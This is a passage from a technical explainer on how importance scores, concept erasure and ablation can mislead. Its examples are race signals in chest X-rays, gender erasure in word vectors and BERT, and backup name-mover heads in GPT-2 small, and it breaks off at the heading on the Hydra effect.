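Finally, they used saliency maps, which score each part of an image by its influence on the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Hiding the regions the maps marked lowered the AUC, in the worst case to 0.67. That fall is large enough that the network probably relied on those regions, but the AUC was still above chance and slightly higher than when race was predicted from all the patient characteristics together.

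### Why every region can score low

If a network spreads its reliance over nine regions, as the random forest did over the tumour measurements, every region can score low on a saliency map. Software often rescales the map so that the highest score appears bright, which can make one region look decisive when its score is barely higher than the others.

The grid experiment helps to distinguish two kinds of redundancy. Suppose each patch yields a score that is normally distributed in both groups, with the same spread, and that the group means are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

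$$AUC = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. An AUC of 0.98 requires $d \approx 2.90$. If the errors in the nine patches are independent, adding the scores multiplies the separation by $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so each patch needs a separation of only 0.97. If the patches are copies, each one has to supply the full 2.90.

| Patches available | Nine independent clues | Nine copies |
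|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Eight | 0.974 | 0.980 |
| One | 0.753 | 0.980 |

Removing one patch barely affects performance whether the patches hold copies of the same signal or weak clues that only work together, but testing one patch alone can distinguish the two cases. Real networks do more than add up nine scores, but the strong results from single patches suggest that most patches are closer to copies than to weak clues.

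### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Hiding part of an image, like shuffling a column, creates inputs unlike any in the training data, so a fall in accuracy need not mean that information was lost. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining. (Sara Hooker, the lead author, is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.)

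Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), tests methods that score pixels. They use a method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. For each percentage, they train five networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. If the method has found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

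The control experiment removed pixels at random from images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A network trained on intact images classified 76.68% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% of images with 90% of their pixels removed. A network retrained on images with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for classification, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy occurred because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

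Removing the pixels ranked highest by three widely used scoring methods (raw gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) reduced the retrained network's performance less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average over many noisy copies of an image, did much better than random choice.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy limits the benchmark, since accuracy may hold up only because the remaining pixels carry the same information as the removed ones. In a test with 16 artificial inputs, four of which carried the signal, they removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, and accuracy stayed level until they began to remove the other four. They therefore recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. But *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive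 Information* (2021) applied the benchmark to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that for three scoring methods accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

Like other scores based on retraining, the benchmark does not measure what the original network relied on. A saliency map could correctly mark every pixel the original network used and still score badly, because the retrained network can learn to use neighbouring pixels.

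Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the shape of the removed area can matter more than the information the scores contain about the network. They removed 90% of each photograph in a bird dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, without using any information about the network. Retrained accuracy was 62% with scattered pixels missing and 5% with the rectangle missing. Most pixels removed at random still have a close neighbour left in the image, but a rectangle removes the neighbours too.

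A method can therefore improve its result by marking smoother areas. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from a range of methods without using the images or the network. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the benchmark result in 76 of 81 comparisons. So a better score does not by itself show that a map is more faithful, though it may still show that the method removed more of the information in the image.

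Each patch in the 3×3 grid is a solid block, so removing it removes neighbouring pixels together. Models could still predict race, which means that the signal recurs across distant parts of the image and does not survive only because adjacent pixels are similar.

### What carries the signal

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify which image features carry the information about race, but others have proposed candidates. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, points to how staff take and process the images. One example is view position, the direction from which the X-ray is taken. If hospitals X-ray one group more often from a particular position, a network can use the position as a proxy for race.

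Such a setting could affect the whole image, which would explain why the signal appears in so many patches. Burns and colleagues found that a network can identify race even from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, without their positions. But acquisition settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues still obtained good predictions when they trained networks on images from a single hospital location or a single type of equipment.

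In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) make a stronger case for proxies in echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained networks on Stanford videos and tested them on videos from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race.

They then varied how closely race was tied to sex or age in the training data. In the most extreme version, every white patient was male and all other patients were female. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 across all the versions, rising towards 0.85 as the tie became stronger. The networks predicted sex or age themselves with an AUC of about 0.85. Changing the racial make-up of the data had little effect on how well networks predicted sex or age. Predicting race from a list of each patient's other illnesses,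 without any video, gave an AUC of 0.62.

Duffy and colleagues conclude that confounders, meaning characteristics that differ between the groups and are visible in the image, could account for most of the race prediction in their data. That explanation is harder to apply to chest X-rays, where models predicting race scored 0.65 from age, sex, disease and body size together and more than 0.95 from the image. An unmeasured confounder might still explain the gap.

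How a hospital could remove the signal depends on where it comes from. The hospital could standardise its exposure settings or balance its training data by age if either of those is the source. But if the signal comes from many small differences in anatomy and health, there may be no single thing to correct.

### Encoded and used

A diagnostic network may contain information about race without using it to make diagnoses. A signal is encoded in a network if a small classifier, called a probe, can be trained to predict it from the network's internal values. The signal is used if the network's output depends on it.

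*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier version of the study by Gichoya and colleagues. The team trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and replaced its final layer with a new one that they trained to predict race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86, which suggested that the network had learned to recognise race while learning to diagnose.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated the test with controls. For Black patients in CheXpert, a probe scored 0.78 both on a network trained to detect disease and on one trained only on everyday photographs. Even on a network with random weights, a probe scored 0.67. A high probe score may therefore show only that the network passes on information from the image, not that it has learned to recognise race.

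A network can encode a signal without using it. Suppose a network computes two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with equal variance. Its diagnosis depends on $x_1 + x_2$ and race corresponds to $x_1 - x_2$, so both tasks need both features. A probe can recover race perfectly from the two features, but the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so knowing the difference does not help to predict the sum.

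To test whether the disease network used race, Glocker and colleagues trained a second network to predict disease, race and sex together. It predicted disease about as accurately as the disease network did. Its internal values varied with disease mainly along one direction and with race along others. They found no strong evidence that the disease network used race, but they warn that their methods could miss weak effects.

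Resampling the test patients so that the racial groups matched in age and disease prevalence removed the differences in error rates between groups in CheXpert for the label "no finding". For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the network still detected 72% of cases in Black patients, against 78% in white patients and 80% in Asian patients. This gap may come from the network's use of race, from errors in the labels or from having fewer Black patients in the training data.

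A more direct test is to remove race from a model's internal values and check whether its diagnoses get worse. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 patient characteristics in six pretrained image networks, including one trained on chest X-rays and one on biomedical images. They subtracted the part of the internal values that each characteristic could predict linearly, a simple form of concept erasure, and retrained the diagnostic classifier on the rest.

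| Characteristic | AUC of a probe | Loss of diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder for a probe to detect than race or sex, but removing it reduced diagnostic performance at least ten times as much. How easily a probe can detect a signal is therefore a poor predictor of how much performance drops without it. The strength of the association between the characteristic and the diagnosis was a much better predictor, and explained about half of the variation in the size of the drop.

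However, the figure of 0.0015 is itself a low importance score, so it cannot show that the original classifier ignored race. The researchers removed only the linear trace of race, and a nonlinear probe could still predict race from what was left with an AUC of 0.91. They also retrained the classifier, so it could compensate for the loss. The score shows only that the linear trace adds little to the rest of the network's information.

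Other evidence suggests that networks sometimes do use demographic signals. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the networks best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. Kim and colleagues did not find a matching pattern when they removed race. One of the two networks that lost most from the removal had the smallest racial gap.

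In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans in which the disease was more common in one sex, then tested them on scans with the opposite pattern. Accuracy fell significantly, as one would expect if the networks had learned to treat sex as a sign of disease. The effect for race was weaker, partly because there were too few Black patients to create an equally strong imbalance. Whether a network uses an encoded signal therefore depends on its training data, so finding that one network does not use race does not show that another network doesn't.

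### Cropping to the lungs

If the signal is spread across the image, a developer might still discard the parts that doctors do not need. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tested three ways of preparing X-rays. Masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping trims the image to a rectangle containing the lungs. CLAHE evens out local contrast.

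Researchers trained networks to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, then used probes to predict race from those networks, using images from MIMIC-CXR (internal) and CheXpert (external).

| Method | Race AUC, internal | Race AUC, external | Diagnostic AUC, internal | Diagnostic AUC, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
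| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Cropping lowered the race AUC from 0.623 to 0.593 on external images and barely worsened diagnosis, but it left the race AUC essentially unchanged on internal images. Masking lowered the external race AUC further and made diagnosis clearly worse. These AUCs are far below those Gichoya and colleagues reported because the networks learned to detect disease, and only the probe learned to predict race. They do not measure how well a network trained to predict race would do on the cropped images.

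Sutariya and Petersen call cropping an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning, in which a network uses race as a substitute for signs of disease. But their probes measure what information the networks encode, not whether the networks use it. With cropping, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on external images but rose slightly on internal ones, from 0.033 to 0.035.

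### When removal creates new bias

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) questions whether developers should try to remove demographic information at all. The paper considers a network whose internal values have exactly the same distribution in two groups. No probe can then distinguish the groups, and the network must predict disease at the same rate, $q$, in both.

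Suppose the true rates of disease are $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$. A predicted rate can differ from the true rate only through errors, so the error rate in each group, $e_0$ or $e_1$, is at least the distance between $q$ and that group's true rate. Adding the two gives

$$e_0 + e_1 \geq |q - \pi_0| + |q - \pi_1| \geq |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the images are. All of that error may fall on one group.

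The researchers tested this on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks, after widening the difference in outcome rates between groups. On a Dutch dataset, removing group information lowered the AUC of the best probe from 0.77 to 0.52. The gap in error rates between the groups rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the AUC for the main task fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

The X-ray results were milder. The tasks were to detect fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. Removing information about sex reduced the gap in error rates between the sexes from about 0.10 to 0.05 and lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.01. But the difference between the sexes in how far predicted risk departed from the actual rate of disease rose from 0.01 to 0.10 for fluid and from 0.01 to 0.07 for an enlarged heart. A doctor would therefore have had less reason to treat the same score as the same risk in a man and a woman. The removal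 was also incomplete, since probes could still identify sex with an AUC of more than 0.6.

Parikh and colleagues got better results by removing group differences only among patients with the same diagnosis. This reduced the gap in error rates on X-rays to 0.02 or less, though the risk scores remained less well calibrated than those of an ordinary network. The method can also hide real differences, for example if patients in one group tend to have a more severe form of the disease. Parikh and colleagues recommend that networks encode only the demographic information needed for accurate and fair prediction, and report that every ordinarily trained network in their experiments encoded more.

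## Word vectors and biographies: gender predicted after gender has been erased

Companies that want to keep a model from using gender or race have traditionally deleted the column that records it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this "fairness through blindness" and explain that it fails when other columns encode the same attribute. For instance, a man could delete the Facebook entry saying whom he was interested in, but an informal study found that the sexual preferences of his male friends still predicted whether he was interested in men. In redlining, the practice of denying loans to particular neighbourhoods, the address similarly stands in for race. Dwork and colleagues add that such redundancy can have discriminatory effects even if nobody knows about it.

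A deleted column has zero importance by definition, so that score is no evidence about whether a lender's decisions follow race.

### Deleting the words

Some words in a biography state the person's gender outright. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They then deleted first names and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mr", and trained the classifiers again.

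To test whether the remaining text still revealed gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues drew equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation alone could not predict gender. A simple classifier based on which words were present predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network did so with 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". So many other words correlate with gender that the researchers did not think it feasible to delete them all.

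Deleting the explicit gender words barely changed the occupation classifiers' accuracy, so those words had a leave-one-out score near zero. But the classifiers still recognised men and women in the same occupation at different rates. With the words included, the simple classifier had recognised 71% of male surgeons and only 54.5% of female ones. Deleting the words narrowed such gaps, but some remained large, and they still favoured whichever gender was more common in the occupation. For the neural network, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell only from 0.82 to 0.74.

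De-Arteaga and colleagues found signs that the retrained network had switched to proxies. It gave the word "women" more weight in predicting occupations than the earlier network had. These weights are themselves a kind of importance score, so they suggest that the network relied on the word but don't prove it.

The researchers also ran the retrained network on biographies with "she" put back. The network gave the word a lot of weight, although "she" never appeared in its training biographies. This is probably because the network received each word as a word vector, a list of numbers learned from how people use the word in other text. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, so the network could treat "she" like the gendered words it was trained on.

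### Subtracting a direction

Word vectors reflect stereotypes in the text from which they were learned. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias by how far its vector points along a "gender direction", which they computed from pairs such as "he" and "she". If $g$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace the vector $w$ of every word that is not gendered by definition with

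$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

The new vector has no component along $g$, so the measured bias is exactly zero. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained new vectors to encode gender in the last coordinate, which a user can then drop.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both methods. They took the 5,000 words that had originally leaned most towards either gender, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which gender, and tested it on the other 4,000. They also sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters without gender labels and checked how well the clusters matched gender.

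| Method | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | Clusters, before | Clusters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the gender direction | 98.25% | 88.88% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Dropping the gender coordinate | 98.65% | 96.53% | 100% | 85.6% |

The methods change how close a word is to "he" and "she" but barely change its distance from other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". These neighbours are proxies for gender, so a classifier that has learned the gender lean of some of them can infer the gender lean of the rest.

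Gonen and Goldberg used the most strongly gendered words, which are the easiest to classify, so the accuracies would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. But a model screening CVs could also exploit these words most easily.

### Erasing what a linear classifier can find

The gender direction was a guess about where gender is encoded. Concept erasure methods use labelled examples to find out what to remove. They edit vectors so that a given class of classifiers can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which dates from 2020, works in rounds:

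1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results.
2. Remove from every vector its component along the direction of those weights.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until its accuracy is close to chance.

A small example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and women average one unit more than men on both. Within each gender, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4. The best linear classifier uses $4x_1 + x_2$, giving $x_1$ more weight because it is less noisy, and is right 71% of the time. Removing that direction leaves only $x_1 - 4x_2$, whose average still differs between the genders by 3 units, so a new classifier is right 57% of the time. A second round removes the rest of the gender signal, but it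 also removes everything else the vectors contained.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do this in one step. They prove that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector:

$$E[X \mid Z = i] = E[X] \quad \text{for every group } i$$

Here $X$ is the vector and $Z$ is the concept. The result holds for convex losses, including the cross-entropy normally used to train such classifiers.

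Equal group means are enough to keep a linear classifier from beating a constant guess under a convex loss. The classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's mean vector. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average output. The classifier therefore cannot do better than if every vector were replaced by its group's mean, and if the means are equal, it would then give every example the same output. If the means differ, a classifier can lower its cross-entropy by giving a little weight to the direction in which they differ.

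Many edits would make the means equal, and LEACE is the linear one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. For two groups, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \Delta\,\frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the group means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors. The fraction estimates how far $x$ lies along the line that joins the two means, and the formula moves $x$ back by that amount. In the example above, this leaves $x_1 - x_2$, which has the same average for men and women. The erasure is complete after one step, and one of the two dimensions survives.

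The difference in the number of dimensions removed is larger in real models. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from BERT, an early Google language model whose vectors have 768 dimensions. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common category.

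They also erased gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than guessing, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the genders in how often the classifier correctly predicted a person's profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement. One possible reason is that LEACE makes the average vectors of men and women equal across all biographies, but not within each profession, so the vectors of female and male surgeons, for example, can still differ in ways that a linear classifier can use.

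### Equal means, different spreads

LEACE does nothing about groups that have the same mean but differ in some other way. Suppose two equally common groups each have a single coordinate, $x$. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in the narrow group, and with mean 0 and variance 9 in the wide group. The means already coincide, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged. But a value far from zero, in either direction, probably comes from the wide group. The two groups are equally likely where

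$$e^{-x^2/2} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,e^{-x^2/18}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x^2 = \tfrac{9}{4}\ln 3 \approx 2.47$$

The best rule is therefore to guess the wide group whenever $|x|$ exceeds about 1.57. This is right for 88% of the narrow group and 60% of the wide group, or 74% overall.

Guessing the wide group whenever $x$ is above 1.57 is right 62% of the time, so even a one-sided rule does better than chance. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about loss and not accuracy. A linear classifier trained in the usual way would settle on a constant guess and score 50%, although a threshold set by hand can do better.

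Vectors are said to guard a concept against a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family can predict the concept from them better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues take this idea from Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023), who studied log-linear classifiers, which turn linear scores into probabilities. A concept guarded against one such classifier is not necessarily guarded against two in sequence. If the first has several classes, the second can sometimes predict the erased concept from the first one's probabilities.

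The two groups above show how this can happen. Suppose a classifier sorts people into three jobs, with scores of $x$, 0 and $-x$. The probability it gives to the middle job is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{x} + e^{-x}}$$

which is highest at $x = 0$ and falls on both sides. A second classifier can guess the wide group whenever this probability is below about 0.17. That is the same rule as $|x| > 1.57$, and it is again right 74% of the time.

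### Erasing with kernels

One remedy is to add coordinates before erasing. The average of $x^2$ is 1 in the narrow group and 9 in the wide group, so if $x^2$ is added as a second coordinate, a linear method can detect the difference and remove it. A kernel is a similarity function that lets a method work with a very large set of such derived coordinates without listing them.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) uses kernels to map word vectors into a larger space and erase gender there. One algorithm searches for a direction whose removal hides gender from a classifier trained at the same time to predict it. A neural network then converts the result back into ordinary word vectors.

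Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted a word's gender lean with more than 99% accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings was right only 59% of the time on average. But a polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%, and a small neural network reached 97% whichever kernel the erasure used. Changing a kernel's settings changes the coordinates it derives from the word vectors, so hiding gender in one set of coordinates need not hide it in another.

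A standard test of bias would have made the erasure look more successful than it was. The test measures whether male names are closer than female names to words for the sciences rather than the arts. The effect size fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel, and just as far with plain linear erasure, but a neural network could still recover almost all of the gender information.

### Matching whole distributions

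Methods from 2025 and 2026 try to give each group the same distribution of vectors, not just the same average. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, present LEOPARD, which looks for a smaller set of dimensions in which the groups have the same distribution and discards the rest. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The stronger version of LEOPARD first runs LEACE to remove the linear signal.

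In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove the dependence gradually. After each step, they train several kinds of nonlinear classifier to predict the concept, then record the highest accuracy and how much useful information remains. In their main comparisons, accuracy in predicting gender or race was still 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods, but close to chance after their method, Obliviator.

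In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks together. The first turns each vector into an erased version. The second learns to reconstruct the original vector from the erased version and the person's gender. Since the second network gets gender separately, the erased version does not need to contain it, and the training penalises any dependence on gender that remains.

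The table shows results for the biographies, all using BERT vectors. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
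| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the last three from Simai and colleagues. Each team trained its own classifiers, so small differences between the two sets of figures mean little. In the second set, the new method keeps 13 points more profession accuracy than the closest alternative at about the same level of erasure, without using profession labels.

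How much erasure harms the main task also depends on the vectors and the task. Using vectors from the language model DeepSeek, Simai and colleagues could still predict profession with 76% accuracy when gender accuracy was about 57%. Saillenfest and Lemberger erased race, inferred from dialect, from a collection of tweets. Accuracy in predicting race fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, while accuracy in predicting whether a tweet was happy or sad fell only from 75.8% to 70.2%. Akbari and colleagues skewed similar data so that up to 80% of happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of sad tweets were in the other. Erasure destroyed more information about mood as this link grew stronger.

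Some of that loss is unavoidable, for much the same reason that Parikh and colleagues gave for groups with different rates of disease. Women are only 14.6% of the surgeons in the biographies, so a vector that reveals that someone is a surgeon also suggests that the person is a man. Simai and colleagues prove that their method removes the concept completely and keeps everything else, but only if the reconstruction is perfect, the erased version is fully independent of the concept, and the rest of the data was independent of the concept to begin with. Biographies do not meet the last condition, and training does not guarantee the first two.

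Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to reduce the damage by separating concepts before erasing them. They measure how much worse a classifier predicts one concept after LEACE has removed another, then transform the vectors to reduce that overlap. Applying this transformation before existing erasure methods raised accuracy for the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, while the erased concept remained about as predictable as before.

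Even data that is perfectly independent of the erased label can still reveal other labels. Dwork and colleagues give an example from advertising. Suppose a quarter of people with HIV have AIDS. An advertising network puts everyone with AIDS into one category, together with a quarter of the people who do not have HIV. Belonging to the category reveals nothing about whether a person has HIV, but an advertiser can avoid everyone with AIDS by avoiding that category.

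It is also hard to prove that a concept has been erased. When one classifier scores at chance, another may still detect the concept. Belrose and colleagues point out that vectors could in principle contain encrypted information that no practical classifier could extract without the key. They conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no feasible method can block every nonlinear classifier and leave the other information intact. The results from 2026 do not refute this conjecture, because they cover only the classifiers that the researchers tried.

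### Erasing at every layer

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's vectors. After a linear method erases a concept at one layer, the next layer can make it linearly readable again. In the example of the narrow and wide groups, a layer needs only two units to compute $|x|$. One passes on positive values, the other passes on negative values with the sign reversed, and the layer adds them. The average of $|x|$ is 0.80 in the narrow group and 2.39 in the wide group, so the two groups' means, which were equal before this layer, now differ.

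Later layers can also rebuild a concept from proxies. After gender is erased at an early layer, the vectors may still encode a biography's mention of a sorority or a women's football team. A later layer that combines information from different words can use such details to estimate the person's gender again.

To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues erase the concept at each layer in order. They fit LEACE to the first layer's vectors, erase the concept there, run the edited vectors through to the next layer, and fit a new eraser to what comes out. They call this concept scrubbing. The erasers have to be fitted in sequence because erasing at one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, and later erasers designed for the original model would no longer fit. INLP removes too many dimensions to be used this way, and applying it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

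They scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, and measured how well each model predicted text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
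| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the models rely on the directions that carry part of speech. SAL, another linear method, does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. Losses after SAL are much higher because it destroys more of the other information, so a researcher who used only SAL would overestimate how much part of speech matters.

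LEACE may also lead to an overestimate. After scrubbing, both Pythia models in the table predicted text worse than a method that uses only the frequency of each word. Losing all knowledge of grammar should not make a model worse than that. Some of the damage must come from later layers receiving vectors unlike any in training, an effect that Li and Janson call spoofing.

### Amnesic probing

Part of speech may be encoded at a layer without being used there. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed a test for this called amnesic probing. A researcher erases a concept from a model's vectors at one layer, runs the rest of the model, and checks whether its predictions get worse. The original experiments erased concepts with INLP. Belrose and colleagues repeated them on BERT, which predicts missing words, and compared INLP with LEACE.

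INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE barely changed the predictions until layer 8 and caused the largest drop at layer 11. Because INLP had removed 360 dimensions, we can't tell how much of its effect was due to part of speech. The LEACE result is easier to interpret. It differs from what we would expect from ordinary probes, because a linear probe predicts part of speech best at earlier layers, where erasing it made little difference.

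The small effect does not show that BERT ignores part of speech in its early layers. LEACE removes only the linear trace, so the next layer may be able to use a nonlinear one. Later layers may also rebuild the concept from the words themselves. In that case each layer's vectors resemble one of the copies in the example of one label and $n$ copies, where removing any single copy has no effect. The scrubbing results make this plausible, because erasing part of speech at every layer did great damage, but they come from LLaMA and Pythia, and Belrose and colleagues do not report erasing one layer at a time in those models.

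An average over all missing words can also hide a large effect on a few of them, as with the component that mattered for one input in 10,000. For example, if erasing gender made the model worse only at predicting pronouns, a researcher would have to score the pronouns separately to notice.

Two further tests would help decide between the explanations for BERT. One is to scrub part of speech from all of BERT's layers and see whether its predictions get much worse. The other is to erase part of speech at layer 5, say, and train a new linear probe on the vectors at layer 8. If the probe succeeds, layers 6 to 8 have made part of speech linearly readable again, and the lack of effect from erasing it at layer 5 is no evidence that BERT can do without it.

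## Attention heads in language models: others take over when one is removed

Erasing part of speech at one of BERT's early layers may have done little because later layers rebuilt it. Researchers have seen something similar in other language models, where later components change their output when an earlier one is ablated and make up for part of the loss. This is called self-repair. It happens within a single run, without any change to the model's weights, because the later components receive different input.

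### Direct and total effects

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. The other main components, MLP layers, process each position separately and consist of thousands of neurons. After the last layer, the model rescales these numbers to a standard size and converts them into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit makes a token more probable.

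Because the final list is a sum, the logit of the correct token is also a sum of contributions, as long as the rescaling stays fixed. A head's direct effect is its own contribution to the logit. Its total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the head and let all the later components respond. In many cases the total effect is much smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because ablation removes the head's contribution and may also deprive later components of information they use.

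### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names and subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. Across 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

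GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues traced most of the task's computation to 26 of them. Some detect that John appears twice, and others use this to steer attention away from John. Three "name mover" heads then give most of their attention to the remaining name and copy it to the output. In more than 95% of cases where the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with below 20% for an average head.

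To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The average still indicates that a name should come next, but not which one. They did not set the output to zero because later components may rely on a head's usual output as a constant, and because zeroing gave noisy results.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads credited with writing the answer, which should have ruined it, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured the direct effects again, they found that other heads were now copying the name. They called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the other four attended to John at least as much as to the correct name.

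Anyone who judged these heads by ablation would have concluded that the three name movers, which write the answer, hardly mattered. The eight backup heads would also have scored low, because they contribute little while the name movers are working. Removing all three name movers at once did not solve the problem, because the researchers had not yet found the backup heads.

### The Hydra effect

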